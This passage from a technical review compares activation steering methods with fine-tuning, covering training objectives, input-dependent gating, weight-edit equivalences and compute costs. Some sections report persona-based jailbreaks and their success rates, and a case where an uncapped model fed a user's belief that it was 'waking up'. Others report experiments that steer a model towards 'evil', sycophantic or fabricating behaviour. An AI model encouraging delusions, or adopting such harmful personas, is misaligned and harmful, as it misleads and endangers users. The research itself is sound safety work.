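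The vector also worked in six languages not used to choose the features, including Japanese and Amharic. In these languages, average formality on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.548 at the formal extreme to 0.245 at the informal one, with most of the change on the informal side. About a tenth of the responses switched to another language, usually English, and the text started to break down at steering strengths above 100. GPT-4o-mini scored the responses for formality, and its scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.62).

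### Training the intervention

A direction that detects a concept well may control it poorly, as the AxBench tests showed. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give an example from Llama-2-7B in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*. They asked the model whether to keep some buried gold secretly or tell the authorities. They then appended the answer letter for keeping it and added a wealth-seeking vector built from activations at answer letters. The model still advised against keeping the gold. The activation at the answer letter evidently did not represent an intention to act on that answer.

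Their method, BiPO, trains the vector directly on pairs of full responses. It uses the DPO loss from the previous section but changes only *v* and leaves the weights frozen. Let *s*(*y*) now be the change in a response's log-probability when the vector *dv* is added, where *d* is 1 or −1 at random. For a response *y<sub>T</sub>* with the target behaviour and an opposite response *y<sub>O</sub>*, the loss is

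$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BiPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(d\beta\,[\,s(y_T) - s(y_O)\,]\big).$$

When *d* is −1 the preference reverses, so training also makes −*v* produce the opposite behaviour.

RePS, from Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, drops the comparison with the original model. Steering often aims at responses that the original model considers very unlikely, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming, and a loss that keeps the model close to its old behaviour works against that. For a response *y<sub>c</sub>* that contains the concept and an ordinary response *y*, RePS tries to increase

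$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta^{+}}{|y_c|}\log p_v(y_c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_v(y \mid x),$$

where *p<sub>v</sub>* is the steered model's probability and |*y*| is the length in tokens. The weight β⁺ is the gap between the original model's log-probabilities for *y* and *y<sub>c</sub>*, or 1 if the gap is smaller than that. If the original model gave the ordinary response −20 and the other −60, β⁺ would be 40, so training concentrates on making the unlikely response likelier.

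A second term trains the same vector for suppression. It projects *v* out of any activation with a positive component along *v*, and rewards the ordinary response instead. RePS needs 72 training pairs per concept. Because it is a training objective, it can also train LoRA matrices or more complicated changes to the activations.

One of these is representation fine-tuning, the subject of *ReFT* (2024). Despite its name it counts as steering here, because the model's weights stay frozen. Its main version, LoReFT, replaces *h* with

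$$h' = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh).$$

The rows of *R* are *r* perpendicular directions of length 1. *Rh* lists the activation's projections onto these directions, and the formula replaces them with new values, *Wh* + *b*. Training sets *R*, *W* and *b*. In the formality example, *r* would be 1 and *R* would be *v*. With *W* at zero and *b* at 6.4, both tokens would get the average formal projection. With *W* equal to *R*, the formula would add the same fixed vector to both tokens, as plain addition does. Any *W* other than *R* makes the size of the change depend on the activation.

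LoReFT usually changes the activations of only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, and attention carries the effect into the response. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) notes that ranks of 4 and above are often effective. For activations of 4,096 numbers, rank 4 means 32,772 trained parameters at one layer, about eight times as many as in a single vector. That is still a small number for fine-tuning. In the *ReFT* experiments, LoReFT trained 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA.

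### Strength that depends on the input

Refusal in many chat models depends largely on a low-dimensional part of activation space, although later work finds more than one direction. Applying the same steering to every request is too crude for refusal, because a model should refuse some requests and answer others. A developer who wants to strengthen refusal therefore needs a way to determine when to apply the steering.

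Some methods make a yes-or-no decision. CAST, as Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, describe it, steers only if the activation is similar enough to a reference direction. Their own method, DSAS, adds a gate *g*(*h*) between 0 and 1 to any existing steering method *T*:

$$h' = (1 - g(h))\,h + g(h)\,T(h).$$

If *T* adds α*v*, this simplifies to *h* + *g*(*h*)α*v*, so the gate only scales the strength. If the gate is 0.9 for the informal token in the example and 0.1 for the formal one, then with α = 3 their projections become 5.7 and 7.3, compared with 6 and 10 under plain addition.

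The gate is a logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs a probability. It learns to separate texts that show the unwanted behaviour from a control set that steering should leave alone. It is trained on the average activation of each text, because the individual tokens are not labelled, but is then applied to one token at a time. For refusal, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues recommend a broad control set of unrelated, safe inputs. A control set of only refusals would not train the gate to leave ordinary requests unsteered, and refusal could spread to them much as it does in fine-tuning.

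Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, used prompting as a guide to how steering strength should vary between tokens. They gave a language model an instruction, such as to be sycophantic, and saved its response. Then they computed the activations for that response with and without the instruction in the prompt. The difference, which shows the instruction's effect at each token, was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, so neither adding a constant vector nor forcing every token to the same projection reproduces it.

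Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), predicts the strength from the activation itself:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,v, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b).$$

Training adjusts *v*, *w* and *b* until the steered activations match the prompted ones. Alternatively, it can adjust them to make the prompted response more likely. PSR can act at a single layer or at all of them. Researchers can train it only on responses that followed the instruction, so it might do better than the prompts it imitates.

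AUSteer, the method of Feng and colleagues, varies the strength more simply, by changing at most 100 individual numbers, each in proportion to its current value. On a set of yes-or-no questions, changing one number in one attention head raised a Llama-2 model's accuracy from 70.5% to 74.5%, while a method that changed all 128 numbers in the head reached 73.7%. Some of the gain may be luck, because the researchers tried many single numbers to find this one, or a general lean towards "yes", because changing the number made that word more probable.

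### Vectors from a description

Every method so far needs new examples or new training for each attribute. HyperSteer instead trains a second network, a hypernetwork, that takes a description such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax" and produces a vector to add to the main model's residual stream.

Sun and colleagues built the hypernetwork from a copy of the main model with the last layers removed. They trained it on about 16,000 descriptions to produce vectors that make the frozen main model write responses suited to each description. In the best version, the hypernetwork also attends to the main model's activations on the user's prompt, so the same description yields different vectors for different prompts. On descriptions it had never seen, this version did better than earlier steering methods that train a vector for each concept. Its performance on new descriptions rose roughly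 with the logarithm of the number of training descriptions. The drawback is that the method requires a large trained network instead of a list of a few thousand numbers.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used clamping to stabilise a chat model's whole persona. The earlier *Persona vectors* project had found directions for single traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Lu and colleagues instead looked for the direction that separates the default helpful Assistant from all the other characters a model can play.

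The experiments used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost, had five system prompts, which were combined with 240 questions to produce 1,200 responses per role. A judge model removed responses that did not play the role. The role's vector was the average activation over the remaining responses.

Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, gave a similar leading direction in all three models. Characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and evaluators and consultants were at the other. The default Assistant lay almost at the edge of the second group. The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the vectors for fully played roles.

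Adding the axis as an ordinary steering vector confirmed that it affects behaviour. When Qwen was told that it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered "Qwen". When steered away from the Assistant, it called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering towards the Assistant made the models more resistant to jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona. Without steering, those jailbreaks produced harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same kinds of question were asked directly.

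Models also drifted along the axis without any attack. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code but moved away when users disclosed emotional problems or pressed the models about their own nature. Harmful responses were more common further from the Assistant end (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52), though many distant personas were harmless.

Constant steering towards the Assistant could damage the model's other abilities, according to Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a summary for general readers. The researchers therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation only when its projection falls below a threshold τ:

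$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(v \cdot h - \tau,\; 0).$$

This sets a lower limit on the projection, despite the name. If *v* has length 1 and τ is 5, the informal token from the earlier example has *v*·*h* − τ = −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and raises the token's projection to exactly 5. For the formal token, the minimum in the formula is 0, so its activation doesn't change.

To choose τ, Lu and colleagues tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections of 912,000 responses, some from the default Assistant and some in other roles. The 25th percentile best balanced reducing harmful responses with preserving abilities. It was close to the Assistant's average projection, which suggests that capping slightly alters many ordinary responses, although Anthropic describes the method as leaving most behaviour untouched.

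Capping helped only when the researchers applied it at several layers at once, probably because each later layer adds to the residual stream and can push the projection back below the threshold. After trying layer ranges of different positions and widths, they chose layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

With these settings, harmful responses to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, though the summary for general readers gives a figure of roughly 50%. Given the starting rates above, a 60% cut would still leave about 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks working. Performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence stayed about the same or rose slightly. But the researchers chose the settings using these same jailbreaks and tests, so results on new ones may be somewhat worse.

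The researchers also replayed several troubling conversations with capping switched on. In one, a simulated user had become convinced that Qwen was waking up, and the uncapped model told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The capped model hedged and did not encourage the delusion. The user's messages in these replays were fixed in advance, and a real person might have responded differently to the more cautious answers. None of the models was a frontier system. The researchers also switched off Qwen's ability to reason before answering, so nobody knows yet whether a single axis would work as well in a reasoning model.

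## When the two methods make the same change

In one common case, steering and a change to the weights produce exactly the same outputs. A linear layer multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix *W* and adds a bias *b*, a fixed list of numbers that training sets along with the other weights. Adding a steering vector to the layer's output gives

$$(Wx + b) + \alpha v = Wx + (b + \alpha v),$$

so a developer can get the same result by replacing *b* with *b* + α*v*. This works for the residual stream too, because the linear layer at the end of each feed-forward block can carry in its bias any constant vector that a developer wants to add there. (Llama models have no biases in these layers, so the developer would have to add one.)

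Permanent steering is therefore a weight edit. Steering differs from fine-tuning in how the developer finds *v*, often by subtracting one average activation from another. The developer can also switch steering off or change α between requests. Steering can be limited to some tokens, such as those after the user's prompt, whereas a new bias applies to the prompt's tokens too.

### One formula for three methods

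Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, treat fine-tuning, LoRA and steering vectors as special cases of one formula. If a method changes *W* by *m*Δ*W* and *b* by *m*Δ*b*, the layer's output changes by

$$\Delta h = m\,(\Delta W\,x + \Delta b),$$

where *m* works like a steering strength. Full fine-tuning of the layer sets both Δ*W* and Δ*b*. LoRA sets only Δ*W*, and a steering vector sets only Δ*b*, which makes the change the same for every input.

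To see how much this restriction lowers performance, they trained all three at a single layer of two models, using the same objectives each time (SFT and the steering objective RePS). They also tested an untrained difference-in-means vector. The table gives overall AxBench scores, out of 2, for ten concepts.

| What changes | How it was found | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.50 | 0.47 |
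| Weight matrix and bias | SFT | 1.45 | 1.13 |
| LoRA matrices | SFT | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| Vector | SFT | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| Weight matrix and bias | RePS | 1.64 | 1.42 |
| LoRA matrices | RePS | 1.65 | 1.40 |
| Vector | RePS | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Vector | Difference in means | 1.06 | 1.00 |

A trained vector did nearly as well as a trained matrix in Gemma and better in Qwen, while the untrained vector did worse than every trained method. The gap between trained and untrained vectors was wider on a classification task about psychopathic personality traits, where the unchanged models scored 50%. The untrained vectors reached 53% and 55%, and vectors trained with the same two objectives reached 88% to 98%. For these attributes, how the researchers found the change mattered more than whether it was a matrix or a vector. Ten concepts are too few to draw firm conclusions from the smaller differences.

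Changing *m* also had similar effects in both methods. As *m* moved away from zero, the model's preference for the concept changed roughly in proportion at first, then levelled off. The model's ability to write a coherent, relevant answer was highest when *m* was near zero and fell as *m* moved in either direction.

### Inside a feed-forward block

Fine-tuning usually changes many matrices at once, and most of them come before a non-linear function. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out how far steering can imitate that. They use the gated feed-forward block found in most recent models, which multiplies the activation *h* by two matrices, *W<sub>g</sub>* and *W<sub>u</sub>*. The block applies a non-linear function φ to the first result, multiplies the two results together number by number (⊙), and multiplies by a third matrix, *W<sub>d</sub>*:

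$$\text{GLU}(h) = W_d\,m, \qquad m = \phi(W_g h) \odot (W_u h).$$

(Here *m* is a vector inside the block, and no longer the multiplier.) If fine-tuning changes all three matrices slightly, the output changes by approximately

$$(\Delta W_d)\,m + W_d\big[\phi'(W_g h) \odot (W_u h) \odot (\Delta W_g\,h) + \phi(W_g h) \odot (\Delta W_u\,h)\big].$$

Steering the input of the block by Δ*h* gives almost the same expression, with *W<sub>g</sub>*Δ*h* in place of Δ*W<sub>g</sub>* *h* and *W<sub>u</sub>*Δ*h* in place of Δ*W<sub>u</sub>* *h*. But it has no counterpart to the first term, (Δ*W<sub>d</sub>*)*m*. The match between the remaining terms is also limited, because a single Δ*h* has to reproduce the effects of two separate weight changes. Both expressions omit terms that grow with the square of the change, so they hold only for small changes.

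A developer who steers the block's output can add the missing term directly. Adila and colleagues steer later still, after the whole layer, once the feed-forward result has joined the residual stream. In a small Llama model, the feed-forward output was only 40% to 70% as large as the layer's total output. Fine-tuning also changes the attention block, and part of that effect reaches the layer's output without passing through the feed-forward block.

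For a constant vector, the two positions are equivalent, since it makes no difference whether the model adds *v* just before the sum or just after it. The position matters here because the method calculates its addition from the activation:

$$h' = h + W_2\,\phi(W_1 h).$$

*W*₁ reduces the activation to a few numbers (eight in the main tests), and *W*₂ turns them back into a vector of the original size. After the sum, *W*₁ can take everything the layer has produced as input. Adila and colleagues also prove that linear steering after the sum can closely approximate linear steering of the feed-forward output alone, provided that the rest of the layer's output arranges the inputs much as the feed-forward output does, with similar inputs close together.

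They trained *W*₁ and *W*₂ at every layer of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, leaving out the non-linear function in the main tests. Steering trained about 0.04% of the parameters, and its average accuracy on six tests of common sense, maths and long inputs was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning. LoRA trained roughly ten times as many parameters. On the two smallest models, LoRA averaged 2.2 and 1.7 points below full fine-tuning, while steering averaged 0.2 and 0.7 points below. LoRA did better than steering on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, where it averaged 0.8 points above full fine-tuning and steering averaged 0.9 points below.

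Steering also did well at general instruction following. After full fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B won 11.5% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. It won 11.3% with steering and 10.5% with LoRA. The standard errors were about half a point, so these results show only that the methods performed similarly.

These results are for steering that is trained, acts at every layer and depends on the input. A simpler version with one fixed vector per layer fell 1.7 to 4.7 points short of full fine-tuning on average. That version is equivalent to fine-tuning only the biases, by the algebra at the start of this section. Even so, it is a much larger intervention than a difference-in-means vector at one layer. None of the tests measured refusal, tone or persona.

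### What each method cannot represent

A layer's output has the form *x* + *W* *F*(*x*), where *x* is the layer's input and *F*(*x*) is the result of the non-linear step. Fine-tuning *W* changes only the second term. Linear steering after the layer multiplies the whole sum by a matrix, so it cannot change the two terms separately. Adila and colleagues prove that using both methods together allows almost any combination of *x* and *F*(*x*), which neither method allows alone if *F* stays fixed.

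Their example has a single number *x* as input and two numbers as output. *F* is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The possible outputs are:

- Original layer: (*x* + ReLU(*x*), 0)
- Fine-tuning: (*x* + *a*₁ReLU(*x*), *a*₂ReLU(*x*))
- Steering: (*b*₁(*x* + ReLU(*x*)), *b*₂(*x* + ReLU(*x*)))
- Both: (*c*₁*x* + *c*₂ReLU(*x*), 0), among others

Suppose that the first output should be the absolute value of *x*, which is 2 for both *x* = 2 and *x* = −2.

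| First output | *x* = 2 | *x* = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original: *x* + ReLU(*x*) | 4 | −2 |
| Fine-tuning: *x* + *a*₁ReLU(*x*) | 2 + 2*a*₁ | −2 |
| Steering: *b*₁(*x* + ReLU(*x*)) | 4*b*₁ | −2*b*₁ |
| Both: −(*x* − 2ReLU(*x*)) | 2 | 2 |

Fine-tuning cannot change the result for *x* = −2, because ReLU gives zero there and so *a*₁ has no effect. Steering always gives results with opposite signs, or zero for both. The two methods succeed when combined, with fine-tuning changing the weight on ReLU from 1 to −2 and steering multiplying the sum by −1. A fixed steering vector would do worse than either, because it moves both results by the same amount and leaves them 6 apart.

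The example depends on *F* staying fixed. If fine-tuning could also reverse the sign of ReLU's input, it could produce *x* + 2ReLU(−*x*), which is the absolute value of *x*. The example therefore shows a limit on fine-tuning one matrix, and full fine-tuning has more freedom. Real activations also have thousands of dimensions, so *x* and *F*(*x*) may lie in different directions, and steering could then separate them. Adila and colleagues note that separating them might require very large numbers in the steering matrices.

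### Training both together

Training both LoRA and steering barely helped at first, although it should help if the two methods can do different things. Early in training, both respond to the same errors in the model's output, and in a small Llama model, with nothing to keep them different, they learned changes in nearly the same directions.

Adila and colleagues therefore required the steering changes to be perpendicular to the LoRA changes. If the columns of *V* are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span LoRA's possible outputs, then

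$$W_2 \leftarrow (I - VV^{\top})\,W_2$$

removes everything that LoRA could already produce. They report gains of up to 3.8% over either method alone. That figure seems to come from a reading test on which rank-8 LoRA scored 84.7% and the combination 88.5%.

Rank-16 LoRA scored 88.4% on the same test. It is a fairer comparison because it trains slightly more parameters than the combination (0.90% of the model against 0.79%). Across nine pairings of model and test, the combination beat rank-16 LoRA five times, by 0.1 to 0.6 points, tied once, and lost three times, once by 5 points. The two methods can complement each other, but the practical benefit so far is small.

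### From fine-tuned weights to steering vectors

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, translate in the opposite direction. They train a separate LoRA change for each behaviour and multiply it by a strength *s*, where 0 gives the original model and 1 gives the fully fine-tuned one. They then calculate how the activation at a chosen layer begins to move as each strength rises from zero. These rates of change form a matrix, the Jacobian *J*, with one column per behaviour. Each column is a steering vector. For an input *x*,

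$$h(x, s) = h(x, 0) + J(x)\,s + r(s), \qquad \lVert r(s) \rVert \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,C\,\lVert s \rVert^2.$$

The remainder *r* is the part of the change that steering doesn't reproduce. *C* measures how sharply the activation curves as the strengths increase, and is zero if the activation moves in a straight line. The bound is proportional to the square of the strength.

An invented example with single numbers shows where the errors come from. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, and that fine-tuning adds *s* to both numbers. The output is

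$$(2 + s)(3 + s)\,x = 6x + 5sx + s^2x.$$

Steering keeps the first two terms. For *x* = 1 and *s* = 1, the fine-tuned layer gives 12 and steering gives 11. With *s* = 2, they give 20 and 16, so the error grows from 1 to 4.

The amount to add, 5*sx*, also depends on the input. To get a constant steering vector, Kunda and colleagues average *J* over many prompts. If half the inputs in the example were 1 and half were 3, the average vector would be 10, but the right values would be 5 and 15. Steering would then add too much for inputs of 1 and too little for inputs of 3. The average still gives the smallest total squared error of any constant vector.

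They tested this on models from the Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families, using three behaviours: answering through elaborate analogies, using bullet points, and writing in archaic, exaggerated language. The prompts covered each behaviour alone, each pair and all three together, and trained classifiers checked the responses. The vectors from fine-tuned weights produced the required behaviour 42.6% of the time. An improved version, which adds small correction matrices chosen partly to keep both kinds of error low, reached 46.4%. The best existing steering method reached 30.3%, and ordinary difference-in-means steering reached 27.4%.

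Those averages combine results for single and multiple behaviours, and most of the advantage came from Qwen, where the improved version beat the best existing method by 39.3 points. The margin was 3.3 points on Mistral and 0.7 on Gemma. Elaborate analogies were the hardest target, at 19.8% overall and 0.5% on Gemma.

When the researchers applied the combined LoRA weights directly, adherence was 79.9%. But they applied the weights at every layer and steered at only one, so the gap does not measure the loss from translation alone. The method also saves no training, because it starts from a fine-tuned model.

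*Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar average. It compares the output of each attention block with and without an instruction in the prompt. The average difference is the constant vector that best imitates the instruction, again measured by squared error, which helps explain why averaging works for ordinary steering vectors. The paper also fits a matrix, so that part of the change can depend on the input, and builds both the vector and the matrix into the model.

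After this edit, Gemma 3 1B could often do a task without the instruction. It translated French words into English with 92.7% accuracy, compared with 97.4% for the original model with the instruction. Accuracy fell much more on naming the capitals of countries, from 79.0% to 47.6%. These results are about turning a prompt into a weight edit, not about whether some prompt could reproduce any given steered activation.

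### Building input-dependent steering into the weights

Steering does not have to be constant to become a weight edit. It only has to be affine, which means multiplying the activation by a fixed matrix *M* and adding a fixed vector *c*. Applied to the output of a linear layer, this gives

$$M(Wx + b) + c = (MW)\,x + (Mb + c),$$

which is another linear layer. Projecting out a direction *v* of length 1 is affine, with *M* = *I* − *vv*<sup>⊤</sup>. Clamping is not, because it moves only some activations, and neither is steering with the DSAS gate.

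Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, look for the most flexible steering that still meets this condition. They train a classifier to score how strongly an activation *h* shows a concept, and steer in the direction that raises the score fastest. Their score is quadratic:

$$f(h) = h^{\top}Qh + q^{\top}h + k, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,(2Qh + q).$$

The change depends on *h* only through a fixed matrix and a fixed vector, so it can go into the weights. They prove that a smooth score has this property only if it is quadratic or simpler, because only then does its direction of steepest increase change at a constant rate, as an affine function of *h* must.

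In the earlier formality example, one token had a projection of 3 and another had 7. Suppose the score is −½(*h* − 5)², which is highest at 5. Its slope is 5 − *h*, so with α = 0.5 the first token moves up to 4 and the second moves down to 6. A fixed vector could only move both in the same direction.

Zhu and Khalili's test with Llama-2-7B shows how much this flexibility can matter. They multiplied the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative ones, which penalises a model for avoiding the question. Quadratic steering scored 20.4%. When they replaced the varying direction with its average over the training examples, the score fell to 13.5%, about the same as for a vector from a linear classifier (13.3%). An ordinary difference-in-means vector scored 18.8%, so quadratic steering had a much smaller advantage over the best constant vector. The two methods also had similar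 attack success rates for refusal. On three kinds of jailbreak, the rates were 9%, 4.0% and 1.0% with quadratic steering, and 10%, 7.8% and 1.0% with the difference-in-means vector.

A weight edit cannot easily replace steering of the residual stream itself, because part of the stream passes through a layer unchanged and has no weight matrix to edit. A bias can still add a constant vector. But a matrix *M* would have to multiply the unchanged part too, so the model generally has to apply it while running. Adila and colleagues' proposition rests on the same fact. Fine-tuning the matrix inside a layer leaves the unchanged part, *x*, as it is, while steering after the layer can change it. Steering is also most expressive at this position.

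### Editing selected parts of the model

Steering vectors can also help a developer decide which weights to edit. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, apply this to individual attention heads and to individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks. They begin with a difference-in-means vector *v* for each block and measure whether each component's typical output points along *v* or against it. Components with little alignment get no edit. The others get

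$$\Delta W = \lambda\,\hat{v}\,\hat{k}^{\top}, \qquad \hat{k} = \frac{W^{\top}v}{\lVert W^{\top}v \rVert},$$

where *v̂* is *v* scaled to length 1. The size and sign of λ depend on the alignment, so the edit strengthens components that support the behaviour and weakens those that oppose it.

Substituting *k̂* into the formula gives the new matrix (*I* + *c* *v̂v̂*<sup>⊤</sup>)*W*, with *c* = λ/‖*W*<sup>⊤</sup>*v̂*‖. The edit multiplies the component's existing contribution along *v* by 1 + *c*. If the component contributes nothing along *v* for a particular input, the edit adds nothing, whereas ordinary steering would still add α*v*. When *c* = −1, the edit projects *v* out of the component's output.

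At equal performance on other tasks, Steer2Edit beat the best of three steering methods by 17.2% on refusing jailbreaks, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening a model's reasoning. The best edits for refusal and truthfulness mostly affected a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning were spread over feed-forward neurons in many layers. That spread may explain why steering at one layer hardly shortened the reasoning.

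### Adding and subtracting weights

Developers can add and subtract weight changes much as they do steering vectors. *Editing models with task arithmetic* introduced the task vector, which is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus those of the original. Adding it gives the model the trained behaviour, subtracting it suppresses that behaviour, and adding several task vectors combines their behaviours. Contrastive weight steering, which Fierro and Roger introduced in 2025, subtracts the weights of a model fine-tuned against a trait from those of a model fine-tuned towards it. Steering vectors can be computed in a similar way, by subtracting one set of average activations from another.

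Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, compare both with steering, Steer2Edit and a method of their own. Their method turns a steering vector into a weight change without any fine-tuning. For a normalised steering vector *s̄*, they add

$$\Delta W = \alpha\,\bar{s}\,k^{\top},$$

where *k* comes from the existing matrix *W* and the average input to the layer. They construct *k* so that the edit pushes the average input towards the trait and, when α is 1, has the same overall size as *W*.

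They first tried to make Llama 3.1 8B act out three undesirable traits, using each method at the strongest setting that kept the text coherent. On a scale from 0 to 100, the "evil" score rose from 0 to 14 with steering, 63 with their own method, 91 with contrastive weight steering and 96 with task vectors. The sycophancy score reached 64 with steering and between 81 and 95 with the weight-editing methods.

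Next they reversed the changes and prompted the model to show the traits. The table gives the results of suppressing all three traits at once. Lower trait scores are better. The last two columns show accuracy on MMLU and on school maths problems.

| Method | Evil | Making things up | Sycophancy | MMLU | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 95.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 68.3 | 77.1 |
| Steering | 17.1 | 56.2 | 28.3 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
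| Steer2Edit | 0.5 | 12.5 | 2.1 | 39.3 | 32.3 |
| Training-free task vectors | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 68.4 | 79.2 |
| Task vectors | 0.3 | 44.7 | 6.2 | 59.6 | 32.9 |
| Contrastive weight steering | 0.0 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 61.4 | 1.5 |

The weight edits suppressed the traits more strongly than steering did, but most of them made the model much worse at maths. Steer2Edit did far more harm here than in its own paper. Part of the reason may be that Perin and colleagues chose each method's strength for producing a trait, then used the same strength in reverse to suppress it. A weaker setting might have suppressed the traits with less damage.

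The training-free weight edit has a large advantage over steering, even though both start from the same kind of vector. In a further test on the same model, the researchers applied both methods at layer 16, including at the same point in the layer, and varied their strength. The weight edit still gave a better balance between trait expression and MMLU performance. The researchers suggest that the advantage comes from storing the change in the weights.

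The bias equivalence counts against that explanation, because adding α*v* to a bias also stores the change in the weights but has exactly the same effect as steering. A more likely reason is that the two methods make different changes. For an input *x*, the weight edit adds α(*k*·*x*)*s̄*, whose direction is fixed but whose size depends on the input, while the steering vector adds the same amount every time. Zhu and Khalili replaced their varying direction with its average, and the drop they saw fits this explanation, but nobody has yet tested it directly by holding the size of the weight edit constant.

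## What each method costs to build and run

Even when fine-tuning and steering have the same effect on a model, one can cost much more than the other. Developers pay for data, training and tuning before release, then for storage and extra computation while the model runs. They have to repeat much of the early work when they switch to a newer model. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which many developers don't have.

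### Data

A prompt needs no training data, though a developer should still test it on some examples. A difference-in-means vector needs contrasting pairs. Ostermann and colleagues cite evidence that results stabilize at about 80 to 100 pairs and improve little after that.

Directions from a sparse autoencoder need no labels, but someone has to train the autoencoder on billions of activations. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes collecting 3 billion activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Collecting them takes about six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each, and the compressed data fill 33 terabytes. Developers can skip this work if a suitable trained autoencoder is already public.

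Steering may not need labelled examples at all. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons in open models partly by looking at the texts that activate them most, then steered with those neurons' vectors. This worked about as well as trained methods and used no labelled examples.

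The amount of data fine-tuning needs varies widely. OpenAI collected comparisons on 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT's reward model alone. Guide Labs, which builds models designed for steering, says in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* that even modest changes through reinforcement learning take thousands of labelled examples. But Xie and colleagues needed only ten examples to make their model refuse most harmful requests, though it also refused many harmless ones. Fine-tuning can make a crude change with as little data as steering, but a more precise change takes a larger dataset.

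### A worked example

Suppose a model has 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, and stores each number in 2 bytes. A steering vector for one layer takes 8 KB. Rank-8 LoRA on two square matrices in each layer adds 65,536 parameters per matrix, or 4.2 million in total, which take 8.4 MB. A fully fine-tuned copy takes 14 GB. Storing 1,000 personas would take 8 MB with steering vectors, 8.4 GB with LoRA and 14 TB with full copies.

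The text of a prompt takes almost no storage, but the model needs working memory for it. For every token so far, each layer keeps a key and a value, the two vectors through which attention looks up earlier tokens. Together these make up the key-value cache. If each key and value has 4,096 numbers, a 100-token prompt needs

$$100 \times 32 \times 2 \times 4096 \times 2\ \text{bytes} \approx 52\ \text{MB}.$$

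Many newer models need less memory because several attention heads share the same keys and values. In Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers and 4 key-value heads for 28 query heads, the same prompt takes about 5.7 MB.

Training needs far more memory than storage does. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, one of the gradient and one of the gradient's square. In a common set-up, each trained weight takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for each average and 4 for a more precise copy of the weight. Full fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion weights therefore needs 112 GB, more than a single 80 GB GPU holds. LoRA needs 14 GB for the frozen model and only 67 MB for everything else. A trained steering vector needs the same 14 GB plus 66 KB. All three methods also have to store activations for the backward pass, which can take many more gigabytes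 with long examples. A difference-in-means vector needs no backward pass, so a developer can compute it on any machine that can run the model and record its activations.

LoRA reduces arithmetic less than it reduces memory use. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition), or 14 billion for a model with 7 billion weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many. Half of those carry the error back through the layers, and the other half calculate the gradients of the weights. LoRA avoids nearly all of the second half, so it takes about 28 billion operations per token, compared with 42 billion for full fine-tuning. Training a steering vector at the middle layer takes about 21 billion, because it has to carry the error back through only half the layers.

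Training on a small dataset doesn't take long. One pass of full fine-tuning over 1,000 examples of 500 tokens takes about 2.1 × 10¹⁶ operations. A single recent data-centre GPU could plausibly perform 200 trillion operations a second and finish in under two minutes. Reinforcement learning takes longer because the model also has to generate the responses it learns from.

When the model generates text, the steering vector adds 4,096 multiplications and 4,096 additions per token. LoRA adds 8.4 million operations per token, or none if the developer has merged it into the weights. A 100-token prompt adds about 52 million operations per token (100 × 32 × 4 × 4,096), because attention compares each new token with 100 more keys and combines 100 more values.

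| Method | Stored per behaviour | Memory for weights and Adam | Training operations per token | Extra operations per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 14 GB | 112 GB | 42 billion | 0 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 8.4 MB | 14.07 GB | 28 billion | 8.4 million, or 0 if merged |
| Trained steering vector | 8 KB | 14 GB | 21 billion | 8,192 |
| Difference in means | 8 KB | 14 GB (no Adam) | 14 billion (forward only) | 8,192 |
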